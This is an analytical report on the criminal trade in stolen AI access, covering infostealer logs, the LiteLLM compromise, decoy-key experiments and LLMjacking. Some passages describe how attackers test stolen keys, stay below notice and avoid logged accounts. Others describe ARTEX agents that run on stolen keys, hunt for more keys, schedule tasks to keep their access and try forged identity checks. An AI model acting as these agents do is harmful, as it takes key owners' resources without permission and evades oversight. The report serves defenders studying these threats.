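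The matches are not evidence that most brokers work for one group. Play, the ransomware group with the most matches, had 15, three with one broker and one with each of 12 others. However, a broker with a permanent customer has little reason to advertise, so a study of listings will tend to miss standing partnerships. In 12 further cases, a ransomware group named the victim before any broker offered access to it. Intel 471 suggests that some brokers and groups may have had a direct arrangement, though a second criminal could also have broken in independently.

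### Access in 22 seconds

Investigators who respond to attacks can observe partnerships that never appear on a forum. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures how long after a break-in a second group has access. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

Twenty-two seconds is too short a time to advertise access, agree a price and take payment. The first group can hand over access this quickly because it often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. In a typical attack, an employee might run a fake browser update from a website, which installs a backdoor that belongs to a ransomware group. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that automation may account for many of these very short times.

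For this to work, the first group must have the second group's malware before it breaks in, so the two must already have an arrangement. We can't tell from this how they divide the money. The ransomware group might pay a retainer, a share of the ransom or a fixed fee for each infected computer. With a fixed fee, the arrangement would still be a sale, but one agreed before there was anything to deliver.

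Mandiant measures handoff time only until the second group has access, which may be well before that group uses it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which a group that spreads fake updates infected a computer. About 70 minutes later, a second group began working in the network, and it went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware. Mandiant stresses that partners can use this ready-made access "on their own timeline", and some may wait days.

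The predicted pause therefore combines two delays. The time spent looking for a buyer disappears when a buyer is already waiting. The operator may still take time to start work, but that delay depends on how busy the operator is and is not evidence of a sale. Even the 2022 median was far shorter than the one-day gap that Shah and colleagues looked for in their 159 accounts, so their method would have missed many hand-offs of this kind.

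The same goes for stolen AI access. Someone who runs models on a key within seconds of its theft could equally be the thief or a partner who receives each key automatically.

The median hand-off time could have fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds because fast hand-offs became more common. If 45 per cent of hand-offs take seconds and the rest take days, the median is days. If the fast share grows to 55 per cent, the median drops to seconds, even if no partnership has changed its methods. Mandiant's result is compatible with a substantial minority of slow, open sales.

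Hand-offs to a second group are also still uncommon across Mandiant's investigations. Help Net Security reports that they appeared in 9 per cent of cases in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022. They matter more in ransomware, where an earlier compromise was the starting point for 30 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent in 2024, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Across all types of intrusion, the figure was 10 per cent. The true share of ransomware attacks that involve a broker could be higher, because an operator who logs in with a bought password may look like any other user of stolen credentials.

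### How dwell time can rise while hand-offs speed up

The median dwell time Mandiant reported rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, still well below the 146 days in 2015. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

Dwell time and hand-off time both start when the attacker breaks in. Hand-off time ends when the partner gets access, and dwell time ends when the company notices the intrusion. Suppose a broker installs a partner's backdoor 22 seconds after breaking in. The hand-off time is 22 seconds whether the partner starts work that afternoon or leaves the backdoor alone for a month. If the partner starts that afternoon and the company notices two days later, the dwell time is two days. If the partner waits a month and the company notices only then, the dwell time is a month.

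The two medians also cover different cases, since dwell time includes intrusions in general and hand-off time includes only those in which Mandiant saw a second group take over. A spy who stays for four months raises the first figure but not the second. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time largely to espionage and North Korean workers, and the share of groups it classed as espionage doubled from 8 to 16 per cent. Faster hand-offs could hardly have offset that rise, because they save hours from a period measured in days.

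The change means that removing the first intruder's malware may not be enough to protect a victim. The partner's backdoor may already be in place, just as extra keys can still work after a company cancels a cloud credential. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat even minor malware alerts as urgent.

### What one firm's cases can show

Mandiant draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but it investigates only intrusions serious enough for someone to hire it. A company whose security software blocks a fake browser update has no reason to do so, so the cases overrepresent break-ins where the next stage of the attack succeeded.

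Mandiant could also be missing slow sales more often than fast hand-offs, which would pull the median down. A known group's malware appearing seconds after the break-in is good evidence of a second party, but a buyer who logs in two weeks later with a purchased password may look like the original thief. Part of the increase from 4 to 9 per cent may also come from better recognition of hand-offs, since Mandiant and its Google colleagues began tracking more than 660 new groups in 2025.

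Forum surveys have the opposite bias, because they capture brokers who are still looking for customers. Neither source can establish what share of stolen access is sold openly. Mandiant's cases also involve targeted attacks on organisations, so they are a weak guide to the infostealer trade, where a thief may collect thousands of logins without choosing the victims.

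## AI logins and keys in the infostealer trade

An infostealer log holds the passwords, session tokens and other data copied from one infected computer. It is the closest AI counterpart to the hijacked mailbox sessions in the 2020 study. The thief often did not set out to steal AI access. Okta, which sells login-management software, describes a user in Israel who downloaded a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV. Malware in the game took the user's ChatGPT session along with other browser data.

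### From infected computer to buyer

The chain starts with developers who write the malware and sell or rent it. Flare's *Inside the Infostealer Arms Race* (2026) lists one product at $295 to $585 and another from $10 a week, and free versions also circulate. Customers spread the malware and collect a log from each computer they infect.

Many of these thieves sell the logs through a shop. Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025) examines the leading one, which offered more than 180,000 logs in the first half of 2025. Three vendors had 81 per cent of the trade. Most vendors had used several brands of malware over the years, so they were probably the developers' customers rather than developers themselves. Buyers rate the vendors and can search for logs that contain a login for a particular website. The vendors fit the definition of an initial access broker, although they sell in bulk and may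 know very little about their victims.

Vendors also give some logs away, which Okta interprets as advertising for weekly or monthly subscriptions. *Malware Finances and Operations* suggests that a thief who has finished with the victims may also release logs so that other criminals' activity hides the thief's own, or that a rival may leak them to do damage. The researchers also found victims from the free logs on sale at Genesis Market, so the same login can reach both paying and non-paying criminals.

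Each infection exposes about 50 logins on average, according to SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026), most of them useless to a buyer who wants AI accounts. Some criminals sell software that sorts logs, and Okta found one tool with a menu for picking out AI session tokens. Others sell the sorting as a service. Flare's *A Glimpse into the "Search Your Target" Market for Stolen Credentials* (2026) analyses 470 forum posts in which sellers offered to search their databases for logins to any company or website the buyer named. One seller promised access within 10 to 15 minutes. Constella's *The Rise of Service-Centric Credential Compilations* describes ready-made packages of logins for a single service, including one for ChatGPT.

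Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found vendors advertising stolen tokens together with "checkers", programs that automatically test whether a token still works. Like escrow on the ransomware forums, a checker protects buyers from bad goods, and buyers in Flare's sample complained of invalid and duplicate logins.

Malware development is clearly a separate business from theft, but the later steps overlap more because the sellers of search services include both malware developers and their customers. Malware is also taking over some of the sorting. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) describes Aoki, an infostealer discovered in October 2026 that puts ChatGPT, Claude and other AI sessions in a separate folder. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes another with a module for eight AI and programming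 tools. The security company Gen Digital has seen developers add AI agent data to another infostealer's collection rules almost every day. A thief who receives AI logins already sorted has less need for a middleman and can more easily use the logins directly.

### What one free dump contained

On 2 August 2026 someone released a free 7-gigabyte batch of logs on the messaging app Telegram, covering 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta's researchers searched it for session tokens and counted how many had not yet reached their expiry dates. These are the figures for the four largest providers and three smaller AI services: Character.ai (companion chatbots), Cursor (a coding tool) and Poe (access to several companies' chatbots). The percentages are calculated from Okta's counts.

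| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired | Share unexpired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Character.ai | 38 | 31 | 82% | 34 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 89% | 26 |

The Google, Microsoft and Amazon rows count company-wide logins rather than AI accounts, because each company uses a single login for all its services. A stolen Google token may open the Gemini chatbot, but it may also belong to someone who only uses Google for email. Amazon's row includes ordinary shoppers. IT Brew (2026) reports that IBM's researchers had the same problem when they looked for stolen chatbot logins. They couldn't identify logins for Google's and Microsoft's AI products because those products have no separate credentials.

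Okta nevertheless concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related session tokens. That conclusion seems to depend on counting Google's tokens, which were on 71 per cent of the computers, compared with 7 per cent for Anthropic's. Okta also sells a product that detects the reuse of stolen sessions and recommends it in the same article, which is a reason to trust its counts more than its broader conclusions.

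OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted most of its tokens separately. Many websites issue JSON web tokens, which contain the user's permissions and often an expiry date, and some websites encrypt them. Okta found 555 unencrypted tokens that were probably for AI services and 2,937 encrypted tokens, mostly from OpenAI. It reports that 1,843 tokens across both groups had not expired. If all of those are among the 3,492 tokens counted here, 53 per cent had not expired.

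The dump also contained 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq (which runs AI models for developers) and OpenRouter (which gives access to many companies' models through one account). These are firmer evidence of usable access than the token counts, because an unexpired token may not work. But the keys came from at most one computer in 245, and Okta does not say how many other keys had stopped working, so the share that still worked is unknown.

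### How quickly the tokens lose value

Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 (29 per cent) were still unexpired on the day anyone could download them for free.

Turning this into a speed would require the dates of the thefts, which Okta does not provide. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the tokens were live when stolen, that the thefts happened on one day, and that half the remaining tokens expired every h days. After t days the surviving share would be:

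(1/2)^(t/h) = 0.29, so t/h ≈ 1.8

If the thefts happened a week before the release, the tokens had a half-life of about four days, and a thief would need to sell quickly. If they happened three months before, the half-life was about 50 days, and the thief would have plenty of time to find a buyer. Okta says many tokens were still valid months after collection, but nobody can check this without dates.

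The differences between providers are more informative. Of these tokens, 94 per cent of Google's were unexpired, but only 29 per cent of Anthropic's. They all come from the same batch, so their average ages are probably similar, and most of the gap presumably reflects how long each company lets a token last. If so, the provider largely decides how long a stolen token stays usable.

However, a thief can still have access after a stolen token expires. Most of the ordinary JSON web tokens in the dump were designed to last between a few minutes and an hour, but websites replace them using a longer-lived token, which infostealers can also steal. Changing the password may not end a session that is already open, as Antipov (2026) points out in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*.

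An unexpired token can also fail, because the owner may have logged out or the provider may have ended the session early. Some companies watch for their employees' details in stolen logs and lock the affected accounts. Others accept connections only from their own network addresses, and a few websites tie tokens to one device. An earlier thief may also have used the token and triggered a security alert. The share of Anthropic tokens that would have let someone in was therefore probably below 29 per cent.

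Paying customers may get newer data. Constella reports that new data often reaches several resellers within hours of an infection, though it gives no measurements. Vendors have little reason to give away tokens they could still sell, so a larger share of tokens probably work in the paid stock than in the free dump, though a vendor who wants to attract subscribers has some reason to include working samples.

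### Why the larger counts are hard to compare

IBM counted about 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials in 2025. The security company SOCRadar reports 225,000 infostealer logs with ChatGPT users' data for January to October 2023. In September 2026, Antipov reported that AI logins from 80,000 organisations had appeared in infostealer logs. These figures can't be read as a trend because security companies collect from different sources and count different things. One ChatGPT login can also appear in several logs, and in several copies of each log.

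Criminals often copy stolen records. When SpyCloud checked a sample of the large password lists they trade, 51 per cent of the records matched infostealer logs it already had. A list can therefore look like a new theft when much of its data is old.

SpyCloud recovered 6.2 million logins and authentication cookies for AI tools in 2025. The figure in its previous report was 895,802, according to BetaNews' *Increase in stolen identity records fuels cybercrime*, but that covered only enterprise AI tools. Much of the apparent sevenfold rise may come from the wider definition. SpyCloud's count of infostealer infections fell from 18 million to 13.2 million over the same period, after police action against several malware businesses.

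API keys are much rarer. Of the 18.1 million keys and tokens SpyCloud found in 2025, only hundreds came from AI platforms. Even if there were 999 and all of them came from infostealers, that would be about one per 13,000 infections, compared with up to one per 245 in Okta's dump. Okta's sample is small and may include unusually many programmers. SpyCloud may also classify Gemini keys under Google's other services. Part of the gap could be a real change, since newer infostealers target AI keys in the settings files of programming tools.

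Both sources report far more logins than keys, so infostealers seem to supply mainly capped subscription accounts and few of the keys that can run up enormous bills.

### What a stolen AI login costs

AI access doesn't seem to add much to the price of a log. In late 2025 eSentire, a security company, found four logs with ChatGPT or OpenAI logins on Russian Market for $10 each. Rapid7 had found that $10 was the typical price for logs there, whichever vendor sold them. Prices had previously ranged from $1 to $100, depending on the victim's location, the quality of the browser session and whether the logins were valid. eSentire also found 25 OpenAI logins posted for free on a forum.

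Sellers can charge more for an account that is ready to use. One seller advertised shared access to ChatGPT Plus for $6.99 a month or $34.99 a year, when OpenAI charged $20 a month. Shared access to the $200-a-month Pro plan cost $24.99, but was out of stock by 1 December. Kirk reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on illicit AI access, though some of it comes from fake sign-ups and promotional credits.

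The Plus seller claimed to have sold 168 Plus accounts and 51 Pro accounts. If this is true, total sales at the advertised prices were about $2,450 to $8,940, depending on how long customers rented the accounts. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what Volkov, the ransomware broker, received from a single ransom.

The seller also promised to replace any account that stopped working within a month. This guarantee makes sense for ChatGPT accounts because a buyer who only wants ChatGPT can use any of them. It would make little sense for a hijacked business mailbox, since a fraudster who wants to invoice a particular company's customers needs that company's mailbox. eSentire's Alexander Feick thinks buyers of shared accounts expect to lose them every few weeks and move on to the next. Replacing revoked accounts is then a routine cost for a seller with enough stock.

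It's unclear how many of these accounts were hijacked. According to the advertisement, customers would share with the "original owner", but eSentire thinks sellers may have taken logins from infostealer logs or bought subscriptions with stolen credit cards. In the second case, the victim is the cardholder, and nobody has broken into an AI account.

There is even less public evidence on API keys. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a forum seller offering "brokered" keys for ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok. The seller was new to the market, and Sophos does not give a price or confirm that the keys worked.

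### Who uses the stolen sessions

The dumps and advertisements are good evidence that the supply is large and that specialised sellers exist. They seldom show whether anyone used a particular token, or who. Okta could not tell whether criminals had logged in with any of the 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens.

Providers are better placed to see how stolen accounts are used. In late August 2026 Anthropic warned some Claude users by email that a "bad actor" had stolen their login sessions with infostealers and was using up their allowances. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) reproduces part of the email. Anthropic had ended the sessions and removed the victims' saved payment cards, and it was refunding charges it identified as unauthorised. Removing the cards mattered because some subscribers had probably turned on automatic purchases of extra credit.

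The email, read literally, describes one party stealing and using the sessions, which would count against the prediction that different parties do each. But Anthropic can see activity on its own service more easily than a sale on Telegram. If the thief had sold the sessions to a relay owner, the accounts would have drained in much the same way.

The email is clearer evidence against quiet use. According to the email, victims might have noticed their limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. An intruder trying to stay hidden would have left the owner enough of the allowance.

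The timing is less clear. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes another part of the notice, which told users that their computers may have been infected "for some time". There may have been a delay between theft and use, but the notice gives no date for either.

Investigators can sometimes identify the user of a stolen key when they have traced the whole attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. However, that key came from a break-in at a software vendor, not from an infostealer shop.

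## How quickly stolen AI keys are tried: the LiteLLM compromise and decoy keys

Infostealers supply many AI logins but few API keys. Thieves find more keys in published code, on the servers that pass requests to AI models, and at the companies that host those servers. In several cases from 2026, investigators know roughly when someone first tried the stolen keys.

### A forgotten key and a malicious release

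LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program send requests to more than 100 AI models in one standard format. Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, reports in *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) that LiteLLM is present in 36 per cent of cloud environments. Companies often give LiteLLM their keys for several AI providers, so someone who breaks into one LiteLLM server may get all of them. In a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that anyone could reach over the internet, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login (Shriki, *Off Guard*, 2026).

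Attackers tampered with LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and October. On 24 March, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions, and Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker, who got in with a key that LiteLLM exposed on 27 May.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives LiteLLM's own account of what happened in October. The mistake in May was exposing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents, in a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. LiteLLM noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

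On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account. That token gave control over all the company's code, and the attacker used it to collect more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release, but it had relaxed the rule that week to publish fixes faster. This let the attacker start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

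| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key, then hides it without revoking it |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key and takes the owner's GitHub token |
| 21 October, about 11:40 | The malicious release goes out |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM notices |
| 13:23 | LiteLLM freezes the release on PyPI, the main site for Python software |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM removes the remaining copies, which were packaged for the Docker system |
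| By about 16:10 | Someone is testing stolen Amazon credentials for access to AI models |

Wiz found that testing of the stolen keys began within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Wiz also counted about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours that the release stayed on PyPI.

The malware took cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). Microsoft found that it ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The 49,000 downloads are not a count of victims, because companies' automated systems often download the same package again each time they build a program. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

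### Months of exposure, hours to a test

In the LiteLLM case, someone was testing credentials from the malicious release within hours. The master key that LiteLLM exposed still worked 136 days later.

The 136 days are how long LiteLLM failed to revoke the key. They reveal almost nothing about how long the attacker waited, because the attacker may have copied the key in May or come across it on 9 October. There is no sign that anyone sold this key, but someone who had only the login records might see a long gap followed by a stranger's login and suspect a sale, as Shah and colleagues did with mailboxes.

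LiteLLM's lapse was not unusual. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, tested Amazon keys it had collected from public sources and found 88 per cent still active. Each of the 768 keys in the title gave full control of a company's account. Amazon restricts keys it detects as leaked, but the restrictions still allow many damaging actions. LiteLLM's master key gave access to a tool that LiteLLM ran itself, so there was probably no outside provider to cancel it, as there is for a Claude key that GitHub finds in public code.

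The four and a half hours is a much better guide to the attacker's speed, but it starts at the upload, not the theft. Someone who installed the release at 13:20 would have lost credentials less than three hours before the testing was under way. An infected computer could also have sent its credentials after LiteLLM withdrew the release, because the malware remained on the computer. The delay between stealing a credential and testing it was therefore at most about four and a half hours and may have been minutes.

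AI access seems to have been a main aim of the attack. The people who tested the Amazon credentials checked which AI models each account could use, and the intruder in LiteLLM's own systems looked mainly for keys to AI providers. It is not publicly known whether anyone later ran up large bills with credentials from this release.

### The October attacks on AI developer platforms

LiteLLM was one of many targets that month. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine companies that disclosed incidents in October and later added three more. The twelve include Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses; Lightning AI, which rents out computing power; and OpenCode, a programming tool. Customers store keys on such platforms to run their programs there, so one break-in can expose the keys of many companies.

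Brev, NVIDIA's service for renting computing power, was a later addition. Read and McCarthy date the breach there to 4–20 October and link to a Tom's Hardware report of 16 days of unauthorised activity. According to the report's headline, the breach may have exposed the keys to customers' rented machines, but the investigation found no evidence of misuse. The 16 days approximate dwell time. We can't tell from them whether or when anyone tried a stolen key.

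According to every public account of these attacks, the intruders looked for the settings where customers' programs store their keys, especially keys to AI services. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp, another programming tool, also reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents attacking together.

The companies were breached in different ways. Fireworks, Lightning and the hosting company Zeabur traced their incidents to stolen credentials, OpenCode blamed an old system, and Warp suspected an outside supplier. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or shared supplier behind the attacks and did not name a culprit.

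OpenCode and CommandCode, which was also on the list, blamed attempts at distillation, or training one AI model on the answers of another. Distillation takes a very large number of requests, which would be a reason to buy stolen access in bulk. This is the two companies' explanation, and it does not identify who was behind the attacks.

*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies had disclosed another twenty related incidents by 23 November. It warns against blaming one group for everything done with ARTEX, an open-source program for running AI agents that attack computer systems. ARTEX has hundreds of modified versions, and unrelated criminals use them. Victims also have some reason to present a break-in as part of an industry-wide wave, because that sounds better than admitting it was due to a forgotten password. "Black October" is probably best understood as a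 name for a trend that may include one large campaign and several unconnected ones.

OpenCode users reported AI bills in the hundreds to thousands of dollars, but the losses went beyond AI bills. Zeabur is closing because of its breach, and thieves allegedly took about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored at Railway, another hosting company.

### What happened to two of the stolen keys

Wiz tracked two business customers' keys after thieves took them from one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone sent a single request with each key, during a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. The request asked for Claude Fable 5.1 and, when that failed, fell back to Claude Opus 5.5, which worked.

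For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day. The requests came from the same small program and followed the same timing on both keys, about a minute apart. Read and McCarthy conclude that a single automated job was checking that the keys still worked.

On one key this changed after four days. Requests from dozens of internet addresses tried one model after another from several companies. A few hours later another program checked how much use the account allowed, and bulk traffic from the same address followed almost immediately. It continued for thirty hours, until the key was fixed. In that time the key carried about 800,000 requests, more than seven a second, and about 90 per cent succeeded. Three-quarters of the successful requests went to Claude's Opus models.

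The checking job could have made at most about 480 requests in the four days before the bulk use began, less than 0.1 per cent of the number that followed. In this case, the owner could still have prevented nearly all of the bulk use by cancelling the key on the third day.

The sequence also looks much like a market with two roles, in which one party tests stolen keys and keeps them in stock, and another inspects a key and uses it heavily. The catalogue of models fits a buyer's inspection, because whoever ran the daily checks already knew that the key worked. However, the checks may have covered only one or two models, and a thief who ran them and was planning heavy use would also want to know which other models were available.

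As with mailboxes, a change of internet address or program doesn't prove that a different operator is using the key. One operator may use one program to check keys and another to run models. McCarthy and Ramati tracked a campaign that used more than 220 internet addresses against a single target, with a different address for almost every request, and they attribute it to one operator.

The four-day wait is more interesting than the change of address. The key could have been revoked at any time, so we might expect a thief who wanted to run models to start at once. But a thief with keys from many organisations may have had more than they could use, like the malware operators with more stolen passwords than they had time to exploit. Wiz's case fits a hand-off well, though the traffic doesn't show whether anybody paid for the key.

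### AI agents that steal keys and run on them

Amazon has clearer evidence that some thieves use what they steal. Its MadPot network of decoy servers around the world records what intruders do. Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, the decoys captured requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX. The requests contained the agents' operating memory, the notes an agent carries from one step to the next.

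An agent normally sends such notes to the AI model it runs on, so the agents, or the people running them, had probably mistaken some of the decoys for AI services they could exploit. This gave Amazon a view of the attackers' plans, whereas a normal decoy records only what attackers do to it.

The agents were looking for AI provider keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, a tool for building AI applications, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. They also searched GitHub and other public collections of code. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) adds that the criminals ran the agents on stolen API keys, and that the agents then searched for more. The agents also tried to get through identity checks by forgery, but failed. Amazon has moderate confidence in a link to a Chinese group.

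These criminals could use AI access immediately themselves, so they did not need a customer. Running many agents is expensive, and they can use each stolen key to run the search for more. They may have bought their first keys from someone else, but they were also trying to get keys themselves, which counts against the prediction that thieves and users are different parties.

On 3 December Amazon described another agent that reached one of its decoys, a fake server offering tools to AI models. One tool appeared to hand out cloud credentials. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that the agent picked out that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. It went on to take 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including scheduling tasks to preserve its access.

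Amazon also saw attempted attacks on AI systems rise by about 800 per cent, or ninefold, in six months, according to *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026). The figure counts attempts, so it does not show how many real companies lost keys.

### Keys that researchers leaked on purpose

In a real theft investigators often have to guess when the thief got the key. Researchers who plant a decoy know when they published it, and sometimes the second at which someone took it. Four tests used Amazon credentials, which can open AI models along with much else:

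| Test | Where the credentials were | When timing starts | First attempt to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entro | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | Publication | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| CyberDesserts | A decoy AI server | Theft | Under 90 seconds for most |
| hrbrmstr | Decoy web servers | Theft | 10 seconds |
| Amazon | A decoy server with tools for AI models | The agent's reading of the tool list | Within 10 seconds |

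Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes how Entro, a company that sells protection for such keys, set up a few Amazon accounts and deliberately published working keys to them. Before anyone tried to run a model, one visitor looked up how much the account was spending, presumably to see what it was worth, and another asked nine times in a row which AI models were available. Attackers then tried hundreds of times to run models, including Claude, but Entro had restricted the keys so that no attempt could succeed.

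Most of the requests came from scripts, but some were labelled as coming from a web browser, and Cabra takes these to be people working by hand. In Entro's logs, a script sometimes checked a key and an apparent person then looked around. The finder may have passed the key to someone else, or a single criminal may have been alerted by their own script. The apparent person could also be a second script, because any program can label its requests as coming from a browser.

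The 17 minutes includes the time it took to find the key, and it is the time of the fastest finder, not of a typical one. Suppose n attackers search independently, and each would need m minutes on average to find a key. If their waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait for the first arrival is m/n. With 35 attackers who each take ten hours:

600 minutes / 35 ≈ 17 minutes

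Somebody can therefore try a publicly leaked key within minutes, even if most criminals are slow. The time until the first attempt is the right number for deciding how soon to revoke a key, but it is a poor guide to how long any one thief waits.

The other tests avoid this problem because they start from the theft. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) monitored a decoy AI server for five days in May 2026 and identified six independent criminal set-ups. Most of the credentials these set-ups took reached Amazon in under 90 seconds.

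In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) reports an even shorter delay on decoy servers that handed out fake configuration files. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Ten seconds later it made 19 requests for the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family, all of which Amazon refused. Its script was disguised as the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and it also searched for files in which programmers keep OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

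On 3 September another machine, in Brussels, tried the same model ten seconds after the decoy issued a credential. The researcher's sensors recorded no visit from that machine, so this case is weaker evidence about who took the credential.

Another operator in the same experiment used different machines to steal credentials and to test them. This operator checked how much email and how many text messages each account could send, and showed no interest in AI. An early test of a cloud credential therefore doesn't always mean someone wants to run models.

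Some criminals now use automated tools to confirm that a stolen Amazon credential works, list the AI models it can reach and look up the account's remaining credit, according to O RLY CYBER (2026), which summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog. The tools often send a model a tiny prompt and cap the exchange at four tokens. Even if all four were output tokens, the test would cost $0.00016 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. An owner who watches only the bill will not notice such a test, although the provider's logs should contain it.

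Decoys probably attract unusually hasty criminals. Tracebit, which makes decoy credentials, ran the ARTEX agent 59 times in a test environment. Its report *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* says the agent touched a decoy every time, usually within five minutes. A careful person who suspects a trap may leave the credentials alone, or test them a week later from somewhere else. Decoys can therefore show how fast automated thieves can be, but not how many thieves are that fast.

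### Whether a fast test means one actor

The delay before somebody tests a stolen AI key has often shrunk to minutes or seconds. But a broker would also test a key before selling it, so even after a fast test, a buyer may not use the key until later. hrbrmstr suggests that whoever sent the ten-second requests could have been checking that the key worked before selling it, looking for free AI use, or finding out what else the credential could open, all of which would begin with the same request.

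Most of the decoys can't show whether a thief planned to use the key or sell it, because they refuse every attempt to run a model, which makes the key useless for either purpose. Entro's visitors tried to run models hundreds of times, more than a seller would need to check a key. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy server for building AI agents and saw one intruder both steal its credentials and try to misuse its AI agent, but this is only one case.

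Speed alone doesn't show whether a stolen key changed hands either, since ransomware partners have completed hand-offs in 22 seconds. A relay could also add each key to its pool without any negotiation. It is more useful to know whether the theft and the test came from the same machine. In the Tokyo case they did, so a hand-off before the test is unlikely, but we don't know what would have happened to a working key afterwards. Separate machines could indicate an automated hand-off, or one operator who prefers not to steal and test from the same address.

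How thieves got a key probably matters more than how quickly they tested it. Anyone can find a key on a public website, so a thief who waits may lose it to a rival or to automatic revocation. A thief who takes a key from inside a hosting company may be the only criminal who has it, and the owner may not know it is gone. That thief can test the key within half an hour, keep checking it with little effort, and wait for a buyer or a reason to use it. The four quiet days in Wiz's case are the best evidence so far that the predicted pause can occur in the AI trade. That pause came after the test, so an experiment with blocked keys could not have detected it.

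## Storm-2139 and Bizarre Bazaar: two operations that resold stolen access

An observer who sees only a stolen key being tested can't tell who will use it, but two cases show more about how stolen access is sold. Microsoft sued the alleged members of Storm-2139, its name for a group that sold access to AI models through stolen keys. Pillar Security, a company that protects AI systems, linked attacks on its decoy servers to a discount shop called silver.inc and named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Investigators have not identified, in either case, a separate thief who supplied the reseller.

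### The first LLMjacking case

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who broke into a system through a known flaw in its web software, found cloud credentials there and used them to try to reach Claude models through an Amazon account. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services. It checked whether a model was available, and what limits applied, without having the model generate a response.

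Brucato concluded that the intruders meant to sell access to other criminals, because they seemed to be using an open-source relay program that hides the credentials from its users. Their script referred to the program, and some of the attempts to use models carried its label. The conclusion is reasonable, but Sysdig saw no customer or payment, and a relay would suit friends sharing stolen accounts just as well. Brucato also suggests that the intruders may have wanted to extract the models' training data.

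The intruders checked whether the account kept detailed logs of requests and answers. According to Brucato, the makers of the relay program say it won't use an Amazon key with this logging switched on. Avoiding logged accounts hides what users ask the models but not how much they use them, which partly fits the prediction that users try to avoid notice. It also keeps investigators from seeing most of the prompts sent through such relays.

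Sysdig estimated that an attack like this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At the time, an Amazon customer could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region with Claude 2, and Brucato took the average of the input and output prices, $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

This hypothetical bill assumes a thief runs at the limit in four regions, day and night, with equal numbers of input and output tokens. Input tokens were cheaper, so if they made up nine-tenths of the same volume, the bill would be about $27,600.

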